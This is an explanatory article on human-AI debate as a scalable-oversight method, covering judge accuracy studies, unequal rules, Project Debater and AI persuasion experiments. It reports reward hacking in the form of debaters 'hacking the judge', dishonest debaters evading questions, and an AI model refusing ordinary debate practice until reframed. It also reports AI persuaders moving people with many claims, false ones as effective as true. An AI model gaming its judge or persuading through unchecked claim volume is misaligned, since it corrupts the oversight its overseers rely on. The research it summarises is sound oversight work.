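# Human-AI debate formats and how unequal debate rules distort what judges learn

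## What a human-AI debate is and what its verdicts are used for

A human-AI debate is a structured argument over a question, in which people and AI systems divide the arguing and judging. Two sides defend opposing answers, usually in turns and under a limit on words or time, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, gives a verdict. Researchers run these debates to find out how well an AI system argues and to produce verdicts they can use to train one.

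The full set of rules is the debate format: who speaks, in what order, for how long, with what evidence, and how the judge picks a winner. A format can be a few loose conventions or something close to a legal code. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 that began at the loose end, with people trading free-text messages. The dishonest debater kept wriggling out, by pretending not to understand a question or by steering the talk elsewhere, so the team added rules. In the later format each debater backs a claim with two to four smaller claims, all within 250 characters, and gets another 250 to object to the opponent's. The debate then moves to one disputed objection and starts again there, narrower each time, until the judge has a single small point to decide. A debater may also question an earlier copy of the opponent, one that has not heard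 the later argument, which makes it hard to change a story halfway. (People have no copies, so a team of two approximates this.)

### Who argues and who judges

Four configurations go by the name, and they answer different questions.

In the most familiar format, a person debates an AI in front of human judges. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) set Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five raters judged every anonymised debate.

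Safety researchers care more about debates between two AIs before a human judge, because people might one day use them to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each copy had three turns of about 100 words. The human judges had no expertise in the subject.

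In some debates in this literature, humans play the part of the AIs. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), because language models of the time could not hold a real argument and because whether people judge debates well is a question about people. However, human debaters who lie may give themselves away in ways a machine would not, for instance by taking longer to write. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues therefore withheld each debater's latest speech until both sides had submitted theirs. They recruited 12 of their 19 participants from New York University's debate team.

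People and an AI can also debate on the same side. Mitchell (2021) describes a debate at the University of Cambridge in November 2019 on whether AI will bring more harm than good. Each team had two people and Project Debater, the IBM system that had debated human champions in public the year before. The system gave the opening speech for each side, using arguments that people had submitted through a website in the preceding weeks.

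### Measuring a debater, or rewarding one

When verdicts are used to evaluate a debater, the usual measure is its win rate, the share of debates it wins whether or not its side was true. The Llama model won 51.2% of its debates, about level with the practised humans it faced. Oxford-style motions seldom have a known correct answer, so a win rate like this measures skill at winning and may not reflect understanding. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models kept up persuasive debates and swayed audiences, yet could not show a grasp of argument quality or of whether a claim had premises behind it.

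In training, the verdict is used as the reward, so reinforcement learning moves the model towards whatever wins verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), explain how their team at Google DeepMind did this. One model, Alice, proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, a second, Bob, attacks it, and a third decides whether Alice was right, which determines the reward. At deployment the team keeps only Alice's first answer.

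In this scheme, people write the rules and audit the results but do not judge the debates, so the scheme depends heavily on the rules. If the judge has a systematic weakness, a debater can learn to win by exploiting it instead of by being right, which researchers call judge hacking. The same weakness in an evaluation would produce a misleading score but would not by itself change the model.

### The 2018 proposal

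Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training on debate verdicts in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to address a weakness in the ordinary method, in which people rate a model's behaviour and the model learns from the ratings. When a system knows much more than its raters, they often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Methods by which people or weaker models supervise more capable systems are now called scalable oversight. The debate proposal assumes a judge weaker than the debaters, because a judge who could check the answers unaided wouldn't need the debate.

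In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That debater wins and the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point. The debaters follow one line of argument until it reaches something a person can settle, without listing everything that matters about the two places. Each debater would have chosen a better line if one existed, so this one is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.

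Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *AI safety via debate* presents this as a claim to test and uses an example to show why it might be true. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it's an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green above or below it, and there isn't. Bob has to tell more lies to support his first one, while Alice needs to find only one detail that doesn't fit.

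The argument has a mathematical version in which a simple, fast procedure H takes the judge's place. If H answers a question q directly, as H(q), it can handle only easy questions, those in the complexity class P. If a single strong system proposes an answer x and H checks it, H can handle questions for which some x makes H(q, x) true, which form the class NP. If an opponent may then attack with any y, some x must exist such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further round adds another "some" or "every". When the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

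Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 80,000 primes below a million (the true figure is 78,498). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, and Alice splits that half in turn. After about twenty rounds, they are only disputing whether one particular number is prime. The judge can refute Alice's original claim by checking her addition and whether that number is prime.

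Bob had to know which half was wrong, and the theory is weak because it assumes he can. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) acknowledges that the 2018 framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. It offers protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more computing power. A cruder version of the problem arises in ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the honest one knew it contained a mistake but could not say where. If arguments stand until somebody shows the flaw, this one would stand. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate training. Its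 key assumptions include the absence of such arguments and that human judgements reliably enough reward the correct answer.

### How researchers test the premise

Testing the premise requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Most experiments also change the game slightly by assigning one debater the false answer and telling it to win. In the 2018 version, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may defend the same answer.

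The simplest way to make the judge weaker than the debaters is to hide evidence from the judge, which creates an information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues had debaters read a science-fiction story and argue about it before a judge who had not read it. The debaters could show the judge short quotes that the system had checked against the story and highlighted as genuine. In a capability asymmetry, the debaters are better than the judge at the task under debate. For example, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before laypeople, with no hidden text. A capability asymmetry is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, but it is harder to set up because ability has no single measure. Carro and colleagues relied on benchmark rankings.

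Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the answer known to be correct. In the story debates it was 84%. When every debate has one true side, accuracy is also the rate at which the true side wins. The truth advantage is the amount by which that rate exceeds 50%, here 34 percentage points. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the opponent helped, so Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent. Their consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much as a debater, so that the judge read as much per round as in a debate. Judges who talked to a consultant were right 74% of the time.

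Even the results of these tests depend on the details of the debate rules. In the 2018 paper's experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the lying debater had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% if that debater could leave it open.

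### Rules that bind one side more

Irving and colleagues wanted evenly matched debaters and thought this would be easy to arrange, since two copies of the same model are equally strong. A debate between a person and an AI has no such guarantee, and even between copies, the rules can favour one side. A rule asymmetry is a rule, written or arising in practice, that limits or favours one side more than the other.

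Some asymmetries are written into the rules. A format might let only the AI quote a source text, or set a word limit for only one speaker. Experimenters sometimes do this on purpose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton had to cap the visible length of Bob's critiques because without the cap he hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the proposal, mentions that players in the first cat-and-dog games usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, who had to invent details on the spot.

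Debates can be unequal in practice even when the rules are the same for everyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had elite debaters and AI models each try to change the minds of members of the public by text chat. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began to appear almost at once. Access to sources can also create an imbalance. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues warn that a model with live internet search has an immense advantage over a human opponent, and they recommend a fixed set of evidence for both.

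An asymmetry can also come from a debater's training. Developers train commercial models not to mislead, while a person arguing against one is under no such restraint. In debates between two copies of an AI, this training restrains whichever copy has to defend the false answer. Carro and colleagues expected their truthfulness-trained debaters to drift towards a shared position, so they required each to keep to reasoning that fitted its assigned side. Debate relies on the premise that lies are hard to defend, but if training makes the liar argue less forcefully, the truth will win more often for an unrelated reason. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some support to this suspicion. Its experiments used subjective questions and recorded each model's opinion beforehand, on the view that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim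 false, whereas earlier experiments had counted any defence of a wrong answer as lying.

An invented case illustrates how much a debate can depend on its rules alone. A judge has to decide why a village library flooded. A person and an AI argue by text, with three minutes for each reply. The AI blames a burst pipe and gives three reasons: the pipe was forty years old, a plumber came the next morning, and the water was deepest by the boiler room, where the pipe runs. The person blames a blocked roof drain. In her three minutes she answers only the third reason, saying that the boiler room is the lowest spot in the building, so water from the roof would have collected there too.

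In competitive debating, an unanswered point counts against the side that failed to answer it, so the AI wins because the person left two of its reasons unanswered. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, so the person wins the same exchange because she exposed one. The competitive rule doesn't distinguish between people and machines, but combined with the time limit it favours whoever can produce three reasons in the time the other needs to answer one. With a few more minutes, the person might have added that plumbers visit flooded buildings whatever the cause.

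The one-flaw rule can also go wrong. If the pipe really had burst, the AI's three weak clues might together have made a fair case, yet she would have won by refuting just one of them. To address this, Irving and colleagues propose requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only when the debater who offered it has overstated their confidence in it.

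## Contests between people and AI, and the effect of speed and length limits

### Project Debater, 2018 and 2019

In June 2018 IBM staged what it described as the first live public debates between an AI system and people, recounted in IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*. In San Francisco its system, Project Debater, argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debating champion. It then debated telemedicine with another expert Israeli debater, Dan Zafrir. IBM chose the motions from a curated list but had not trained the system on them.

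*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format in which its system debated people, a simplified form of parliamentary debate. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion. The two then alternated, with up to four minutes each for an opening speech, four for a second speech and two for a closing statement. Both sides spoke aloud under the same time limits, so neither could say much more than the other. They had equal time to prepare, but a person can read only a few articles in 15 minutes, while the system searched an index of some 400 million for claims and evidence. It also drew on a store of general arguments that people had written or edited for recurring themes, such as the argument that bans can create black markets.

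Project Debater was weaker at replying. It listed points the opponent might make, converted the opponent's speech to text, and checked which of those points had come up. It answered the ones it found with prepared responses. For any other point, it had at best a stock answer triggered by a word such as "harmful".

Noam Slonim, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the audience voted on the motion before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won. His team also asked audiences which side had better enriched their knowledge, and Project Debater scored significantly higher than the person in almost all its debates. It did less well at changing votes. Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports that Ovadia moved two people, out of a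 few dozen, towards her view. Slonim counts one win for Project Debater and one near tie in 2018.

In February 2019 Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion, before about 800 people. *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, reports that 79% of the audience supported the subsidy before the debate, 13% opposed it and 8% were undecided. Afterwards 62% supported it and 30% opposed it. Natarajan won because the result depended on the change in votes, and his side had gained 17 points. Most of the audience still agreed with Project Debater, so it would have won if only the final vote had counted. It would also have won on the knowledge question, by 58% to 20%.

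The scoring rule favoured Natarajan before anyone spoke because, as Slonim and colleagues point out, he had 87% of the audience left to convince and Project Debater had only 21%. Suppose the two were equally persuasive and each converted a quarter of the other's supporters. Support would then fall from 79% to 62.5%, and opposition would rise from 13% to 29.5%, almost exactly the result in the hall. The vote is therefore compatible with two equally persuasive debaters, but also with a clear win for Natarajan, because the totals don't show how many people switched in each direction.

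Since one live debate proves little, the team also had crowd workers rate speeches on 78 motions without knowing who or what had produced them. Project Debater's opening speeches scored well above those of other automatic systems, and close to those of human experts, though significantly lower. Its main difficulty was finding enough to say. In an analysis of 36 further motions, its speeches averaged 1,496 words on the motions where it scored best and 793 on those where it scored worst. A person says roughly 1,500 words in ten minutes, so on its weak motions the system could not fill its time. (Length was not the whole explanation. All the speeches with errors running right through them, such as long stretches off the topic, also fell in the low-scoring group.)

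### The Cambridge Union, 2019

In 2019, Project Debater opened for both teams in a Cambridge Union debate on the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reports that IBM had collected more than 1,100 short arguments from the public. The system sorted 570 of them as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, discarded some as irrelevant, and condensed each side's arguments into five themes. Mitchell, in *Debating with Robots*, found the themes thinly developed and suspects that a length limit was the cause. The text box on the submission website held only a few hundred characters and had no room for links or footnotes.

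The human speakers used this material. Mitchell counted 17 references to Project Debater in their speeches, six of them to particular arguments. Sharmila Parmanand, who spoke second for the motion, extended Project Debater's point for her side about job losses, then attacked its claim for the other side that AI reduces human error. Project Debater made at least one mistake, offering an argument about bias as a point in AI's favour. Because the same system served both teams, neither had more AI help. The audience of 300 voted by choosing which door to leave through, and 52.1% rejected the motion.

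Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor who argued for the motion, told the audience that he was communicating at about 2,000 bits a minute and that Project Debater could communicate at around 60 billion. The difference hardly mattered in that hall, because the machine had to speak at a pace people could follow, but it matters a great deal in written exchanges.

### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

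Belluzzo and colleagues ran 100 Oxford-style debates between 20 people and Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose language model that argued without any of IBM's special machinery. Five raters judged each debate, and the model won 256 of the 500 verdicts, or 51.2%. Raters who read the same debate tend to agree, so these verdicts carry less information than verdicts on 500 separate debates would. The margin of error is between four and ten percentage points either way, so the model may have been a little better or a little worse than the people it faced.

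The raters also scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by mean performance score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most points of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. Raters seldom gave it the win because of its presentation, which may be why it ranked so high but won only half its debates.

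The raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a person. It is unclear whether they changed their minds because the winner argued well, or picked the winner because they had come to agree with that side.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. The result is best read as showing what a good open model could do then, and it probably understates what current ones would do in the same format.

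### An AI debater with formal rules

Rules can also govern which moves a debater may make, and *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* tests this. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a formal dialogue model, a set of rules from argumentation theory that treats a conversation as a game. A player may assert a statement, ask whether it is true, challenge it by asking why, withdraw a commitment to it, or demand that the other player resolve an issue. A player asked whether P is true may answer only "P", "not P" or "no commitment". In early trials the model sometimes challenged everything a participant said, point by point, so the researchers limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

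They then ran 38 debates with people who were not professional debaters. Each participant chose a topic, preferably one they felt strongly about, and the model took the opposite side. Twenty-eight debates were against GPT-4 Turbo with the rules and ten were against ordinary ChatGPT. Participants conceded ten of the 28 debates against GPT-4 Turbo and one of the ten against ChatGPT. They rated the AI's persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5 with the rules and 3.1 without them.

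The rest of the comparison is less reliable. The paper reports that 11% of participants changed their minds after facing the rule-bound model and 3% after facing ChatGPT, percentages that are hard to get from ten debates. It also contradicts itself about who won. In one place, independent annotators judged that the human side won 44% of the debates against the rule-bound model and 30% against ChatGPT, but in another the figures are 29% and 50%. The study therefore cannot show whether the rules made the model harder to beat. The two systems also differed in more than the rules, since ChatGPT came with its own instructions from OpenAI.

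The researchers saw that typing put people at a disadvantage, because the model always produced well-formed text while participants had to compose theirs on the spot. They converted the transcripts to audio, gave both speakers similar male voices, and played the debates to 15 listeners. Five listeners did not know that AI was involved, five knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and five knew exactly which speakers were AI. The uninformed listeners reported a change of position 62% of the time, against about 34% and 35% in the other groups. With five people in a group, a few unusual listeners could account for much of that gap. The audio also removed only the visual differences in the writing. The AI's turns were as long as before and still contained everything it had been able to write without having to type.

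### Elite debaters against AI in text chat

The strongest evidence on speed and length comes from four preregistered text-chat studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, members of the public rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

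The researchers tried to give the human side every advantage except AI. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, received three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI models also beat the best performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and ordinary crowd workers by 8.2. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

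The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up by bringing back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

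In a separate condition, the researchers limited the AI's replies to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, to match the debaters in the first study. The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points without these limits and 0.0 with them, with an uncertainty of under two points either way.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
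|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

(The gap of 6.0 for the elite debaters compares them only with the AI models in their own study. The 4.6 above comes from an estimate that pools three studies.)

The length limit was harder to enforce than it sounds. Told to keep to a given length, some models regularly ran over and others fell short, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day. If E is the average length they wanted, p the share of the conversations already collected and M the model's average so far, the limit for the next day was

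ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the target is 51 words and the first 40% of the conversations averaged 60. The new limit is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies. The cap therefore applied to the average across the whole experiment, and single replies could exceed it. A debate format that cuts speakers off at a word limit, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton did with their AI critic's visible text, is stricter.

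The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show for certain which mattered. Length seems more important, because conversations were limited to ten turns and a fast 50-word reply carries no more information than a slow one. The delay doesn't seem to have driven people away either, since conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI. A person, though, can't give longer replies without taking more time. At the elite debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would have taken more than eight minutes.

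Some of the rules in these chats also restricted the humans more than the AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, to keep out AI-generated text, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. The ban on pasting did not affect the AI, but a debater with eight hours of research had to retype any of it she wanted to use. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might be faster where they can paste prepared answers.

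### Volume and eloquence

One explanation for the AI's lead is that it made more factual claims. Using an automated fact-checking system, the researchers counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, so padding would probably not have worked as well. When the researchers held the number of claims constant, they found no statistically significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

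People's ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation by only six or seven. People found the slowed AI more human-like than the unrestricted one.

Rhetorical style explained little of the AI's lead. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this did not shrink its lead. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

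The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, however. The coached debaters' extra 1.6 claims per conversation were a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The coached debaters therefore got more persuasion out of each claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the person or by explaining each one at greater length. This made up for making less than half as many claims as the slowed AI, but it was not enough against 37 claims.

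The experiment also leaves open why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a larger number may make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If each claim adds a little, a judge who hears 37 true and relevant points has good reason to move further than one who hears five. If the number itself persuades, a debater could move the judge with 37 weak points.

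The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### Persuading one person and winning a debate

These conversations differ from the judged debates that researchers hope to use for oversight. The stances concerned policy questions with no agreed answer, so judge accuracy cannot be calculated. A persuader succeeded by moving the other person towards the assigned stance, whether or not it was a good one. No opponent argued the other side, so any objection had to come from the person the AI was trying to persuade, who had not prepared and was reading hundreds of words at a time. Among the formats in debate research,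 this one is closest to consultancy, but consultancy experiments check the judge against a known correct answer.

The lack of an opponent matters most when a persuader makes many claims. If a persuader makes 37 claims unopposed, the only check is a listener who, on the evidence above, rarely spots the false ones. In a debate, an opponent could attack any of the 37. Making that many claims would be a liability under the one-flaw rule but an asset under competitive debating's rule on unanswered points. The 4.6-point lead can't be used to predict who would win a debate under either rule.

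Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) as one of the earlier signs that AI could match or surpass ordinary people at persuasion. It came closer to a debate, because participants argued against GPT-4 or another person. But the opponent was trying to persuade the participant, and no third party judged between them. Some human and AI opponents also had personal data about the participant. In a judged debate, the equivalent would be giving one side a profile of the judge, so that it could choose the arguments most likely to work on that judge while the other side had to guess.

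The persuasive effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had wondered whether long, rapid messages left people too little time to think of objections. Opinions formed that way tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect did not, keeping 14% of its original size compared with 5% for the human persuaders.

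### When people debate with AI help

At Cambridge in 2019, both teams had the same AI assistant. If only one side has such help, the effect probably depends on when that side is allowed to use it.

The coaching study comes closest to testing the effect of help given before a contest. It gave some of the best debaters in the world eight hours with an AI that could show them a better reply to any message they had received. Afterward they used more facts but were about as persuasive as before. They still had to type their replies themselves, which may be why the practice helped so little.

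Preparation may matter more in formats where debaters bring their material with them. In American policy debate, teams research long cases in advance and read prepared evidence aloud. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush (2025) presents DeepDebater, a system that builds and argues such cases, and reports that expert human coaches preferred its arguments, evidence and cases. A team that used such a system before a tournament could bring material that coaches rate more highly and read it aloud without breaking a rule against live assistance.

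AI help during the debate removes a different limit, because a person who can paste in an AI's replies has its speed and length. The tie in the slowed condition suggests that most of the AI's advantage came from these. Pasting was banned in the chat experiments to prevent this. A spoken debate limits the benefit even without such a ban, since a debater with an AI on her phone still has only four minutes to talk. She could choose better points and research them faster, but could hardly say more than her opponent. In a written debate without a word limit, she could send five times as much text as an unaided opponent, who would have to answer it at his own typing speed.

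Allowing both sides to use AI doesn't guarantee equality either. Richer campaigns and companies may have better systems, although Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap and capable AI could also help small charities compete with larger rivals. They also point out that a developer can tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone has the same access. A model that argues fluently for one position and refuses to defend the other helps only one side. In the trials for the formal-rules study, ChatGPT refused to debate at all until the researchers opened with a prompt describing it as a bot that helps the user practise.

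AI help can also introduce errors that the debater didn't make. At Cambridge, the argument about bias that Project Debater had put on the wrong side went into the opening speech of the team defending AI. An attentive opponent could have used it against them. A debater who pastes replies as fast as they arrive has little time to catch such a mistake. Judges may also miss it, since few people in the chat experiments could tell a false claim from a true one.

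## Rules on quotations, citations and outside sources

In the chat experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An evidence rule gives a judge some protection by making debaters support their claims with material they could not have invented. The rule researchers have studied most closely lets debaters quote from a text that the judge cannot read.

### Quoting a hidden text

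Michael and colleagues used this rule in their story debates, whose stories averaged about 27,700 characters. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge saw each quote highlighted, and a side panel listed all the quotes so far in the order they appeared in the story.

Without a limit, the debaters could eventually have pasted in the whole story, and the judge could simply have read it. Two debaters using their full allowance reveal 500 characters a round, so this would take about 55 rounds. Michael and colleagues also gave judges a reason to stop early. A judge who ended with probability p on the right answer, after choosing t times to continue, scored

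log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Raising a judge's confidence in the right answer from 70% to 80% adds 0.19 to the score, more than the 0.05 deducted for another round. Raising it from 95% to 97% adds only 0.03. The debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and had a program check their quotes from a story. Debaters put tags around the words they wanted to quote, and the program looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw matching quotes marked as verified and other tagged quotes marked as unverified. The program did not check untagged quotes. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Debates ran for three rounds, with each argument capped at 150 words, so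 quoting more left less room for explanation.

A quote is verified if that exact string of words appears somewhere in the story. A quote with one word changed fails the check, but "the captain lied" passes even if the full sentence is "nobody believed the captain lied."

The two studies used the same collection of reading-comprehension questions, with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The percentages are judge accuracy.

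| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser (consultancy) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These results are from 2023 and early 2024, and the models used are far behind current ones. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so an unaided judge would have done little better than guessing. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% on a separate, smaller set of questions, so the gap between it and the other figures is approximate. For comparison, people who had read the stories at their own pace got 89% of the hard questions in the collection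 right.

GPT-4 had the same quotation allowance as the human debaters but used it badly. Two human debaters together quoted 362 new characters a round out of a possible 500, while two copies of GPT-4 quoted 127. In debates, 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. In a debate between a person and a current model, an equal quotation rule would probably favour the model, which can search a whole story for a useful line in seconds.

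### How much the quotes do without the arguments

Two earlier experiments found that debate did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and to pick one to three snippets of the story as support. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the full story to choose between the answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also saw the snippets. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

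Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only snippets, 72.8% when they also read arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

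Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debates did better than those in earlier studies. Judges in the earlier studies had the story in front of them and could skim it instead of weighing the arguments. They also could not ask questions, and the debates stopped after at most one refutation, so a writer never had to defend a claim for long.

These results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges benefit mainly from seeing well-chosen passages of the text. Khan and colleagues tested this by running three versions of their debates with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue. Arguments of any kind helped the debater defending the wrong answer. The researchers kept arguments in their main experiment because people find debates without them unnatural to read. In a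 survey of their human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on the quotes.

However, it also matters that the quotes in a debate come from two people with opposite interests. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story, more than the debaters did, yet judges were right less often after consultancies than after debates. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer, and there was no opponent to quote it.

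In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 78% with one adviser who supplied quotations, and to 88% when an opponent was added, so roughly two-thirds of the gain came from the adviser alone. For the model judge, the adviser added six points and the opponent 22.

A debate opponent presents its own quotes and replies to the other side's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these by giving a model judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never respond to each other. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing both cases accounts for more than half of debate's gain over a single consultant on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones, while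 replying added at most four points.

These experiments are therefore better evidence that opposing debaters find the right passages than that judges can reach the truth by following an argument. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar, that debate helps most when it gives a judge missing information. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when there is no hidden text, debate does not significantly beat asking the weaker model directly.

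### What a genuine quote leaves open

Debaters on opposite sides can quote the same line. In an example from the two-turn study, an alien ship has carried off some passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the passage where the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself and says its masters would be displeased. The writer with the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives in good condition.

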